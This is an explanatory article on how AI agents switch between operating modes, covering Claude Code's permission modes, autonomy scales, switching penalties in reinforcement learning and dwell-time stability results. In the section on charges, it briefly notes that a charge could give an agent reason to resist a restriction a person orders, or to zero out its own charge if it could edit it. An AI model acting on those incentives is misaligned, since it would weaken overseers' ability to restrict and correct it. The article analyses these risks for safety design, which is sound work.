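# Costs and safeguards for switching operating modes in AI agents

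## What an operating mode is and what changes when an agent switches

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that acts on a person's behalf, for example by editing files, running programs, searching the web or sending messages. Many agents have several operating modes, which are settings that determine what the agent may do and which of its actions need someone's consent. In one mode the agent may only read and propose a plan, in another it asks before each action, and in a third it acts without asking.

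People who build agents have to decide how easily an agent should switch modes. They can let it switch instantly and freely, or they can penalize the switch, delay it or require someone's approval. Each of these safeguards takes away some of the speed and flexibility that made several modes worth having. The same choice arises for agents that can change their own design.

An agent's authority is the set of actions it may take without asking. An expanding switch enlarges this set, and a restricting switch shrinks it. The agent's architecture is its model, prompts, memory, tools, planner and checks, and the way they connect. The mode can change while the model, memory and tools stay the same.

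### A coding agent's day

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has all three kinds of mode. *Permission modes*, part of its documentation as of November 2026, gives the rules for switching between them. Suppose a developer wants to change how an online shop calculates sales tax.

The session opens in auto mode, the default, and the developer presses Shift+Tab three times to switch to plan mode. In plan mode, the agent can read files, run commands to explore the code and write a plan, but it may not edit the source. When the plan is ready, the developer approves it and chooses to review each edit by hand. This choice also switches the session to Manual mode, where the software asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The agent may now edit the source, but it can do little more without asking than it could in plan mode.

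After an hour of sensible edits, the developer tires of the prompts. On a command's prompt, the developer picks the option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, which is an expanding switch. A reviewer model, a separate AI model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, now checks the riskier actions. Ordinary edits in the project folder go through without review.

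In the afternoon, the agent tries to run a database migration on the live shop. The reviewer model blocks it three times in a row, so auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. The developer reads the command and approves it, and auto mode resumes. Later, the agent reaches a tangled refund module and switches itself into plan mode. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, an agent needs permission to leave plan mode but not to enter it.

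The session has changed mode six times, with the same model and tools throughout.

A mode usually carries instructions as well as permissions. Pocock's *Agent mode*, an entry in the AI Hero dictionary of AI coding terms, defines a mode as a permission setting bundled with text that the software adds to the agent's prompt. Without that text, an agent whose edits are blocked keeps proposing them and tries another way when the software refuses one. Modes vary in how much they rely on enforcement rather than instructions. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, found that plan mode was mostly text. The editing tools stayed in place, and the model received repeated reminders that it was in a read-only phase. Anthropic's newer documentation says plan mode blocks edits, except in terminal sessions where the user has made available the mode that skips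 nearly all checks. In those sessions, any edit the agent attempts during planning runs. Ronacher habitually gave the agent all permissions, which may explain part of the difference between his findings and the documentation.

An agent's mode and architecture can also change together. Claude Code has an optional setting that uses Anthropic's Opus model for planning and its Sonnet model for execution. With this setting on, every move into or out of plan mode also switches the model, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*.

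### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) measure autonomy by how far an agent's designers let it operate without the user's involvement. They imagine an agent whose model, tools and computer stay fixed, and ask it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. They then describe five versions that differ in the user's role.

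| User's role | What the agent does | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when called on; the user plans the work | Managing the plan; calling on the agent or approving its actions |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Taking over at any point; a shared view of progress |
| Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback |
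| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approving such actions; setting the conditions for approval |
| Observer | Does everything | An emergency off switch |

The operator's agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser. The approver's agent picks a format for the finished report and asks only for a yes or no.

Claude Code's modes fit this scale loosely. Plan mode resembles the consultant's row, and auto mode resembles the approver's. Manual mode fits partly in two rows because the agent plans the work but needs consent for most of its actions, a control that Feng and colleagues list for operators.

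The scale treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at ExxonMobil, rating what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what it may do from A1 to A5. One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4, capable of open-ended work towards a goal, but the company runs it at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream systems. The company could lower it to A2, where it would only give advice, and later raise it again without reassessing its capability.

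Feng and colleagues propose a scheme that would make it harder to change an agent's architecture without review. An outside body would certify the highest level at which a given agent may operate in a given environment. A new tool or environment could void the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. A change of mode below the certified level would not require renewal.

### Who approves an action, and whether anyone can undo it

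*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it. The approval requirement depends on how the designers arranged oversight, while reversibility depends on what the tool does and how difficult or expensive it is to reverse the action in practice. Whether an action needs approval is therefore not enough to judge whether it is safe.

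They use "agency" for what a system can perceive and affect, and divide it into five levels: working only from text supplied to it, using safe local tools, reading outside sources, making changes that are easy to undo, and making changes that are hard to undo. Writing a pending case note that a caseworker can still amend is on the fourth level. Submitting a filing that takes a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse is on the fifth. Switching the agent from asking first to acting alone doesn't change either action's level, but it removes the person who might have stopped the filing.

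A public-sector agent that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible office made such a switch. Its designers considered having an expert confirm every dispatch, but as the sorting became more accurate, they left that step out of the production version and sent only low-confidence items to a person. The agent then had more authority than it would have had under the confirmation rule, while its emails were as hard to recall as before. Safin and Balta class these emails as reversible, partly because recipients can catch a mistake. That reasoning holds for a misrouted invoice but less well for an email that has shown personal data to the wrong office, so how reversible an action is depends partly on which harm one considers.

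Designers can also make an agent's actions easier to reverse without changing its mode. If the agent writes to a draft layer and a separate step makes the draft official, a mistake means discarding only one draft.

### Three meanings of cost

Switching may take time, money or effort. Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model with every request, and the provider keeps a cache of what the model has already processed. Reading from that cache costs roughly 10% of the normal input price. Each model has its own cache, so a new model can't use the old one's. With the cache, a conversation of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) costs about as much to read as 10,000 new tokens. After a switch, all 100,000 are charged at the new model's full input price. According to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026), asking the large Opus model an easy question at that length is cheaper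 than switching to the small Haiku model.

Changing the permission mode keeps the cache because Anthropic left the editing tools in place when it built plan mode. A message tells the model which mode it is in. Removing the tools would have been the obvious design, but it would have broken the cache. Switching may be more of a problem in other systems. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a design pattern called *AI Mode Switcher* that lets users turn an AI component on and off, and warns that repeated switching may hurt performance in systems that must respond almost instantly.

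A switching charge is a penalty that someone adds on purpose, such as points subtracted from an agent's training score each time it changes mode. The charge need not reflect the effort of switching, so a designer could put a large charge on a switch that takes a millisecond. Claude Code's confirmation before a change of model looks similar, but it warns of a real expense. At the terminal, it appears only when there is a live cache to lose.

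Finally, a switch can close off options and so lose what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Some of this loss comes from the switch itself. For example, a Claude Code user who starts a session without enabling the mode that skips permission checks cannot enter that mode later in the session. More of the loss comes from what the agent does afterwards. The developer in the example can leave auto mode with one keystroke, but doing so will not restore a table the agent has already deleted.

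### Who starts the switch

A user, the agent or an automatic rule can start a switch. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a command that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can type to enter a read-only mode for planning. Claude Code's model can enter plan mode when a problem looks hard. The model in Google's Gemini CLI can request the same change, but the user has to confirm it, according to *Gemini CLI planning tools*. An automatic rule returned the developer's session to prompts after three blocks in a row, and it would have done the same after twenty blocks in total.

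Starting a switch and approving it are separate acts. When Claude Code's agent finishes a plan and asks to leave plan mode, it starts the switch, and the user decides whether to approve it.

Which safeguard makes sense depends on who or what starts the switch. A training penalty can shape what a model learns to do, but it doesn't affect a developer who switches modes by pressing Shift+Tab. A confirmation prompt or a waiting period might slow the developer down. If an automatic rule makes the switch, a designer who wants fewer switches has to change the rule's thresholds.

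### Should switches be slow or free?

The case for slowing switches is that a mode governs many actions at once. Approving a single command covers only that command, but when a developer accepts auto mode, the decision covers every action until the next switch, including ones the developer didn't anticipate, such as a database migration. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) builds a framework on this caution. Its agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill and cannot promote itself. Nearly every promotion requires both evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation, while demotion is automatic when quality drops.

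There is weak evidence that people take larger decisions more seriously. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents and 3% of its requests to take a single action. Approving a plan also means approving a switch of mode. The evidence is weak because users may reject a plan for being bad, not because they take the decision more seriously.

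The right mode changes as a task progresses. Pocock describes one task that starts with planning, moves to approval prompts for the first delicate edits, then to automatic edits once the agent has shown that it understands the change, and finally to an unattended run inside a sealed environment. "Changing mode costs you nothing," Pocock writes, because the conversation carries on where it was. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, draws on a survey in which developers did not want one uniform level of control. Users also give agents more authority as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in a higher share.

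Friction can also backfire. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks. Those prompts were for single actions, but if switching modes became as tiresome, users might well start in the least restrictive mode and stay there.

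The two sides are partly talking about different problems. Pocock is right about the effort a switch takes in current tools, but that effort is separate from the options an agent may destroy after a switch that expands its authority. A switch that restricts authority is less contentious because it mostly delays work. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for a personal agent, lets any change that reduces authority take effect immediately.

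Another way to lower the stakes of switching is to have each mode cover less. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task, tool and policy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests rules for each type of action instead of one rule for a whole session. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, already works partly this way. Its users can turn off confirmation for routine shell commands, but the agent must still ask before it submits a workflow or writes to its own configuration, where a change could loosen its permissions without a mode switch.

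## Charging the agent for each switch

A switching charge gives an agent a reason to stay in its current mode unless the benefit of the new mode will make up for the charge.

### The break-even rule

An agent should switch only if the gain it expects over its whole time in the new mode exceeds the charge. This means g × T > c, where g is the expected gain per hour, T is the number of hours the agent expects to use the new mode, and c is the charge.

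Suppose an agent earns 2 units more per hour by acting alone than by asking first, and the charge for each switch is 5 units. The agent must spend 2.5 hours in the new mode to break even. If it will later have to switch back, the two charges total 10 units and it needs 5 hours.

Suppose the better mode changes every hour. Over a ten-hour day, an agent that never switched would spend five hours in the wrong mode. An agent that always switched to the better mode would earn 10 units more before charges, but it would switch nine times and lose 45 units to charges. An agent that follows the break-even rule would therefore never switch.

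The agent is right to stay if each switch really uses 5 units of computing or of somebody's attention. If the charge doesn't reflect any real use of resources, the agent has given up 10 units of useful work and saved nothing. Some switches already take the agent time. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) describes agents that may have to think for several steps before they change their approach, and suggests this as an alternative to an added charge. A designer who also charged for those steps would count them twice.

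A charge for each switch limits the number of switches only if the agent also has a fixed budget. *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) gives an upper bound of M/λ switches, where λ is the minimum charge per switch and M is the maximum total charge. For example, a budget of 20 and a charge of 5 allow at most four switches. Without a budget, an agent that gains 6 units from every switch and is charged 5 can keep switching indefinitely.

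Agents built on language models can learn a rule of this kind. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that decides at every step whether to write a new plan or continue with the old one. This is a smaller decision than a change of permissions, but the rule has the same form: replan only when the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks. The drawbacks they count are the text the model has to generate, the delay, and the erratic behaviour that comes from changing plans too often. In training, they reduced the agent's reward only for the generated text and relied on the task's own reward to discourage delay and erratic behaviour.

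Before any training, a large Llama model was tested planning at various fixed intervals in two settings: Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, and a search through a partly visible graph. It did best at intermediate intervals in both. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often. Telling models to plan only when necessary was unreliable, because they tended to plan always or never.

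They then trained a smaller model to decide for itself when to plan. A larger penalty made it plan less with little loss of performance. People could also steer the trained agent by writing plans for it, and with those plans it collected diamonds in Crafter, which it never did alone. A penalty that teaches an agent to do without written plans could therefore make it harder to guide, even if its score doesn't drop.

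### The deliberation cost

Much of the work on charging for switches comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Some reinforcement learning systems learn sub-policies called options. One option might take a robot to a door and another might take it through. A controller picks an option, which determines the actions until it ends, and then the controller picks again. An option resembles an operating mode because one choice governs many actions, but it carries no permissions.

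Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, called their charge a deliberation cost. Choosing an option takes computation, while following one takes very little. Their learner maximizes the expected value of this sum over all time steps t:

Σ γᵗ × (rewardₜ − η × switching costₜ)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later amounts count for less, and η is the weight on the charge. The charge at each step is proportional to the probability that the current option ends there, so it applies even if the controller then picks the same option again.

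Long options spread the charge over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average charge per step is (1 − γκ) × η. With γ at 0.99, this average is η for an option that always ends after one step, and about 6% of η for an option with a 95% chance of continuing at each step.

The charge acts as a margin in the decision to end an option. Let Q be the value of continuing with the current option and V the value of letting the controller choose afresh. Without a charge, training makes the option more likely to end wherever Q − V is negative. With a charge of η, this happens only where Q − V + η is negative, meaning that continuing is worse than choosing afresh by more than η. For example, if choosing afresh is worth 10 and η is 0.5, training makes an option worth 9.4 more likely to end, but not one worth 9.7.

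Harb and colleagues needed this margin because, in their experiments on Atari video games, options trained without a charge soon ended at every step. An agent can reach the best possible score by choosing every action separately, so nothing in the reward favours long options. With a charge, the agent playing Amidar, a game set on a grid of paths, kept the same option along a corridor and ended it at certain intersections, where it had to choose a direction.

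The scores in the four games rose with a moderate charge and fell with a larger one:

| Weight on the charge (η) | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

In these runs, the learner counted only the immediate charge when deciding whether to end an option. When it also counted future charges, the results were erratic, and one setting scored zero on Hero. An earlier agent without options had scored higher than all of these variants on Breakout and Hero, though under different starting conditions. The table doesn't show how much scores varied between runs. These are early results, but later work still builds on the formula.

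The case for a charge is weaker when the options are fixed, as most operating modes are. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, cites a proof that an agent with fixed options does at least as well when it can drop an option as soon as Q falls below V as when it must finish each one. The collapse occurs when the agent is still learning its options, so a designer using fixed modes needs another reason for a charge. Switching may use up real resources, or the agent's estimates may be so noisy that it would otherwise keep switching between two modes of nearly equal value.

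A charge can also keep an agent on one course for too long. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), another overview, notes that the deliberation cost can speed up learning but may leave the agent with a worse policy. It also notes that some agents fail by using a single option for the whole task. According to *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL*, small errors in an agent's model of its surroundings compound during a long option. The surroundings may also change while the agent isn't checking them. The best length for an option therefore depends on both these errors and the charge.

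### Charges that adjust themselves

A fixed charge is hard to set because the agent switches too often if it is too low and stays with an option too long if it is too high. In *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025) replaced the fixed charge with 1/(1 + k), where k rises each time the controller picks the same option again and returns to zero when it picks a different one. The charge is therefore 1 for a new option and shrinks as the agent keeps choosing it. Average reward rose in four simulated control tasks, including from 681 to 1,287 in the one with a four-legged robot. They compared their method with an agent that paid no charge, so the gains don't show that a shrinking charge beats a well-chosen fixed one. They also warn that the agent may come to depend too much on one option.

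How long an agent has used an option is only a rough guide to whether it should continue. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) instead learns a separate charge for leaving each option in each situation. The target charge is the current option's value minus that of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. If the current option is worth 10 and the best alternative 7, the charge should be 3. If the goal then moves and the current option is worth only 4, the charge should fall to zero.

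Harb and colleagues' fixed margin blocks switches that would bring only a small gain, whereas the learned charge, if the estimates are accurate, penalizes only switches that would lose value. In the example where the better mode changes every hour, the learned charge would drop to zero each hour and the agent would switch. That helps if switching is free. If each switch takes up a person's attention, the designer has to account for that separately, because the gap in value between two options doesn't include it unless the reward does.

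The agent cannot learn a useful charge by maximizing its own total. The charge only subtracts from that total, so the agent would do best by setting the charge to zero. Ammoura and colleagues avoid this by training the charge separately to match the gap in value. Any agent that could edit its own switching charge would have the same incentive to set it to zero.

They tested the method with ten random seeds, or independent training runs. One test was Four Rooms, in which an agent finds its way through doorways to a goal. Every method reached the goal in every evaluation episode, so the comparison is about how directly the agent got there:

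| Charge | Steps to the goal | Switches to a different option | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed, 0.005 | 33.0 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Fixed, 0.01 | 30.2 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Shrinking with use (Leal and colleagues) | 68.7 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Learned from the gap in value | 19.1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The agent that switched least took by far the longest route, so reducing switches is a poor goal in itself. The two fixed charges also led to somewhat longer routes than no charge, although the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

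The other test was Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. After 250 training episodes, Ammoura and colleagues moved the goal. In the next ten episodes, the agent with the learned charge succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed charge and 15% for the shrinking one. Over the full 250 episodes after the move, the figures were 97%, 88% and 89%. When they changed the obstacles instead, the agent with the learned charge succeeded in all of the first ten episodes, compared with 87% and 74% for the other two.

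The early figures varied widely between seeds. With a fixed charge, the 18% success rate had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. The Pinball tests also didn't include an agent without a charge, so they show which kind of charge adapts best but not whether any charge was needed. The learned charge depends on the agent ranking its options correctly, and after a sudden change it may reflect outdated values for a while. The method also assumes that every option is always available, but operating modes that need someone's permission often aren't.

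### Charges that depend on the pair of modes

A designer may want to charge more for some switches than for others. In *Feedback Solution to Optimal Switching Problems with Switching Cost*, Heydari (2014) considers machines with several modes, such as a valve with three positions, and uses κ(i, j) for the charge for switching from mode i to mode j. The charge is zero if the mode stays the same. At each moment, the controller adds up each mode's running cost, the charge for entering it from the current mode and the expected future cost, then picks the mode with the lowest total. The best choice therefore depends on both the machine's state and its current mode.

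One of Heydari's examples applies the break-even rule to a round trip between two modes. The controller has two seconds to bring a number close to zero. Mode 2 works faster while the number is above 1, and mode 1 works faster below that. Starting from 1.3 in mode 1, the controller stays there because the total cost is 0.155, compared with 0.156 for switching to mode 2 and back. Starting from 1.8 in mode 1, it makes both switches because they reduce the total cost from 0.297 to 0.197. The paper gives the charge as 0.1 per switch, but this must be a misprint, since two such charges would already exceed 0.156. A charge of 0.01 fits the totals. With that charge, the round trip from 1.3 adds 0.02 in switching charges and reduces the rest of the cost by only 0.019.

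Charges that vary by pair of modes would let the designer of an AI agent charge for expanding switches and leave restricting ones free. But a charge on expanding switches can also discourage restricting ones. Suppose the agent is charged 5 units for switching from asking first to acting alone, and nothing for switching back. An agent that is acting alone expects that asking first would be better by 2 units an hour for the next two hours, after which it would want to act alone again. It would gain 4 units by switching but be charged 5 to return, so it stays. The charge may also give an agent a reason to resist a restriction that a person orders.

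Heydari's formula also allows negative charges, which a designer could use to reward an agent for giving up authority. But if the charges for switching to a mode and back add up to less than zero, the agent can collect rewards by switching back and forth.

Training a controller with the switching charge can work better than adding a threshold afterwards. Heydari compared the two approaches on the task of holding the fluid in a tank at a set level. One controller was trained with a charge of 0.01 per switch. The other used an older method that trained without a charge and then rejected any switch that gained less than 0.01. The first had a total cost of 0.340, including its extra switches, and the second 0.468. A controller trained with the charge can make a necessary switch at the best moment, while a threshold added afterwards tends to delay it. For an AI agent, this suggests that adding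 a charge to a finished model may work less well than training with it. Heydari used the same charge for every pair of modes, so the experiments don't test whether varying it by pair works better.

### The price of finding out

The break-even rule assumes that the agent knows what the other mode would gain. Often it can find out only by trying that mode, so it is charged for switching to learn as well as for switching to act. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues worked out how much this matters in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026). Their learner picks one of several actions in each of T rounds, loses between 0 and 1 each time, and is charged 1 for every switch. They measure its regret, which is its total loss, including charges, minus what it would have lost by sticking with the best single action.

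If the learner sees after each round how every action would have done, its regret grows roughly as √T, with or without a charge for switching. If it sees only the result of the action it took, the charge raises the growth rate from √T to T^(2/3), because the learner can compare two actions only by switching between them, and each switch incurs the charge. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this raises regret from 1,000 to 10,000.

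Earlier work had established these two extremes. For the cases in between, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that the lower rate holds exactly when, for every pair of actions, taking at least one of the two reveals how both would have done. If any pair fails this condition, regret grows at the higher rate or faster. A third action that reveals everything doesn't restore the lower rate, because the learner has to switch away from the pair to use it.

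Asking first and acting alone may form a pair that meets the condition. When an agent asks first, each refusal shows roughly what would have gone wrong had it acted alone, but when it acts alone, nobody records what a person would have refused. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a simple method for such pairs. While the learner is in the mode that reveals nothing about the other, it switches to the revealing mode at random, about once every √T rounds, where T is the total number of rounds. It then stays there for as long as the revealing mode has done better since the switch. In a run of a million rounds, it would switch about once per thousand rounds spent in the unrevealing mode.

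The theorem assumes that the losses are fixed in advance, whatever the learner does. It therefore doesn't cover an agent whose mistake in one round, such as deleting a database, makes every later round worse.

### A charge does not measure safety

When each switch carries a charge, the agent changes modes only if it expects to gain more than the charge. Suppose an agent expects to gain 50 units by switching to acting alone, and 3 units by returning to asking first before a delicate database migration. A charge of 5 allows the first switch and blocks the second. Raising the charge to 60 would block both, along with nearly every other switch. If the agent underestimates the harm it could do when acting alone, the charge does not correct that error.

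*Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that decides whether a person or a machine should steer a simulated car. The system incurs a penalty for human control and another for each switch, because every handover adds to the driver's mental load. The simulated human was more reliable in heavy traffic and the machine in light traffic. The system learned to hand control to the human when traffic grew heavier, but it did so more often when both penalties were zero. The experiment removed both penalties together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the switching penalty. It does show that penalties meant to spare the driver can reduce handovers to the human when the human is the safer driver.

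Harb and colleagues found that the effect of a charge also depended on its size relative to the rewards in the game. A charge that stops an agent from acting alone to save 4 units will not stop it when 400 are at stake, and mistakes may also do more damage in tasks with more at stake.

A switching charge also applies only at the moment of the switch, so it is the same whether the agent then acts alone for a minute or a month, and the charge for leaving gives the agent a reason to remain. If the danger grows with the time spent in a mode, a running cost, added at each time step, fits it better. Heydari's controller could use one too. Adding 0.01 to the cost of each time step in one valve position made the controller use that position less, without any charge for switching. The designer of an AI agent could do the same for a mode with broad authority, but would first have to judge how dangerous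 the mode is.

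## Minimum stays and two-threshold rules

A minimum stay limits how often an agent can switch modes. After every switch, the agent must remain in its new mode for a set time, however much it expects to gain by leaving. A switching charge alone sets no such limit, since the agent can keep switching as long as each switch gains more than the charge. Control theorists, who study how to keep machines such as robots and aircraft on target, call the minimum stay the dwell time. They use it mainly because rapid switching can make a system fail even when each of its modes would work on its own, not because switching takes effort.

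### How two stable modes can fail together

A mode is stable if it brings the system back to its target after a disturbance. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give an example with two stable controllers, which are rules that choose the next correction from the system's current state. The state consists of two numbers that should both be zero. Suppose the system starts one unit away from zero and nothing else disturbs it. The matrices in the example then give these distances from zero:

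| Step | Controller 1 alone | Controller 2 alone | The two alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.37 | 1.26 | 3.37 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.97 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.78 |
| 20 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 6.81 |

Controller 1 more than triples the distance at first, then roughly halves it at each step. When the two controllers alternate, controller 2 takes over right after the overshoot, and controller 1 returns and overshoots again before the distance has fallen far enough, so the distance grows by about 18% every two steps. A minimum stay prevents this by giving each controller time to make up for the disturbance it causes at the start.

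An AI coding agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose one mode starts a repair by rewriting a shared interface, which breaks other files until the agent updates them, and another mode starts by restoring the old interface. The agent would finish the repair if it stayed in either mode, but if it kept alternating, it would only break and restore the interface.

### How long the average stay must be

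Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, worked out a sufficient length for systems in which an AI agent adjusts its controllers and chooses between them. Their first theorem uses a number V that measures how far the system is from its target. Each mode has its own version of V, because a state that is nearly right for one mode can be a poor starting point for another. The theorem also uses these quantities:

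- γ (gamma) is the rate at which V shrinks while the mode stays the same and the agent isn't adapting. In the previous section, γ stood for a discount factor.
- ν (nu) is the largest factor by which V can jump at a switch.
- ρ (rho) is the greatest speed at which the agent adjusts its own parameters.
- L is how strongly those adjustments affect V, so L × ρ is the most that adaptation can slow the shrinking.
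- τ (tau) is the average stay in a mode.

The system returns to its target if γ is greater than Lρ and

τ > ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

In the proof, V shrinks at a rate of at least γ − Lρ between switches. Each switch multiplies V by at most ν, which adds at most ln ν to ln V. If the average stay is τ, switches add at most ln ν / τ per second on average, so V falls in the long run if ln ν / τ is less than γ − Lρ.

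The faster an agent adapts, the less often it can switch if the guarantee is to hold. Suppose ν is 2 and γ is 0.5 per second. Without adaptation, the average stay must exceed 1.39 seconds, the time V takes to halve and so offset a doubling at the switch. If adaptation uses half the margin, so that Lρ is 0.25, V takes twice as long to halve and the average stay must exceed 2.77 seconds. If adaptation uses the whole margin, no stay is long enough for the guarantee to hold.

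The condition applies to the average stay, so individual stays can be shorter. In any period of T seconds, the agent may make up to N₀ + T/τ switches, where τ is the average stay and N₀ is a fixed allowance for switches that come close together. With an allowance of three and an average stay of two seconds, it could make eight switches in ten seconds, some in quick succession. The agent can therefore reverse a mistaken switch immediately, as long as it doesn't do so too often.

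Eslami and Yu tested the formula on a simulated system with two stable modes. Without adaptation or delay, the formula predicted that the average stay had to exceed 1.30 seconds for the system to be stable. They report an observed boundary near 1.2 seconds in the text, but about 1.35 in the caption of their stability map. The lower figure is consistent with the theorem, but the higher one would mean that some average stays above 1.30 seconds were unstable, which the theorem rules out. They estimated γ and ν from the two modes, so errors in those estimates may explain the small mismatch. The simulation supports the predicted boundary approximately, but not to two decimal places.

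They also warn that an agent can destabilize the system by always choosing the mode that looks most effective at the moment. This does not contradict the proof, cited in the previous section, that an agent with fixed options loses nothing by dropping one as soon as another is worth more. That proof uses the true long-run value of each option, which includes any problems a switch causes later. An agent that compares only immediate effects ignores those problems, and a minimum stay partly corrects for this.

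### One margin for every kind of change

Delay, like adaptation, uses up the margin γ. The agent takes time to reason, call tools and decide whether to switch, so it acts on old information. Eslami and Yu add these delays together and show that they slow the shrinking of V by up to β times the total delay, where β is the system's sensitivity to delay. In their simulation, β was 2.5, γ was 0.609 and ν was 2.2. With those figures, a delay of a tenth of a second raises the required average stay from 1.30 to 2.20 seconds, and a delay of about a quarter of a second uses up the whole margin. A check that holds up each switch would add to the total delay.

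Their second theorem combines everything in what they call a stability budget. The system is stable if γ is greater than the sum of five terms:

- the speed of adaptation, times the system's sensitivity to it
- the speed at which the agent revises its goals or other parts of its design, times the sensitivity to that
- the total delay, times β
- ln ν / τ for switches between controllers
- ln ν / τ for changes of architecture, with their own values of ν and τ

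Here, an architecture change means rearranging the parts of the control system, for example by adding a component that estimates the state. In one simulation, Eslami and Yu switched between a controller that used the state directly and one that first estimated it. Each controller kept the system stable on its own, but switching between them frequently made it unstable because each switch disturbed the internal state of the parts involved.

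Because the jump in V enters the budget as a logarithm, a large but rare change can use less of the budget than a small, frequent one. For example, an architecture change that multiplies V by 5 every 20 seconds uses 0.08 per second, while a mode switch that doubles V every 4 seconds uses 0.17.

Eslami and Yu ran two simulations of the combined budget. In the stable run, the average stay was 4 seconds and the delay was 0.03 seconds. In the unstable run, the average stay was 0.4 seconds, the delay was 0.2 seconds, and the agent adapted more than twenty times as fast.

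| Part of the budget | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Margin γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Adaptation | −0.120 | −2.800 |
| Delay | −0.075 | −0.500 |
| Switching | −0.197 | −1.971 |
| Left over | 0.217 | −4.662 |

Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the remainder is a reliable early warning of instability, but two runs are weak evidence for this. In the unstable run, adaptation alone used more than four times the margin and switching alone used more than three times, so the run doesn't test whether several moderate demands add up to instability. A better test would have kept each term below 0.609 and let only the total exceed it. The budget is also conservative, as they acknowledge, so a system that exceeds it may still be stable.

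The budget shows why a designer can't set a minimum stay once and leave it. In the stable run, the terms for adaptation and delay allow an average stay as short as 1.9 seconds. If the agent adapted twice as fast, that minimum would rise to 2.7 seconds, even with the same modes and switching rule. Different components of a system often control different terms. One may handle learning, another may pick the tools, and a third may select the mode. No component can check the total alone, so Eslami and Yu propose that the components share a budget or that a supervisor regulate them together.

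### Two thresholds instead of a clock

A designer can also produce a minimum stay without a timer. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses a two-threshold rule, which control theorists call hysteresis. If the temperature changes by at most half a degree per minute, at least four minutes must pass between switches, because the temperature has to cross the two-degree gap.

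Eslami and Yu prove the general version. The agent calculates a score, enters mode 1 when the score reaches h, enters mode 2 when it falls to −h, and otherwise stays in its current mode. If the score changes by at most M per second, each stay lasts at least 2h/M seconds. A designer can then choose h so that 2h/M exceeds the average stay the theorem requires. If that average is 1.39 seconds and the score changes by at most 0.4 per second, h must be greater than 0.28. The gap between the thresholds can vary by situation, but the guarantee depends on the narrowest gap.

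This result holds only if the score changes smoothly. A language model that rates its own confidence may give 2 out of 10 at one step and 9 at the next, crossing both thresholds at once. The two-threshold rule then guarantees no minimum stay, though a timer would still enforce one.

Noise causes the same problem on a smaller scale. *Eureka* (Wong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that can hand part of a long task to a specialized sub-agent and later return it to the general agent. It decides by estimating how much the sub-agent saves. Suppose the true saving is zero, the system's only threshold is also zero, and the errors in the estimate alternate between +1 and −1. The system then switches between the two agents at every step, even though the task hasn't changed.

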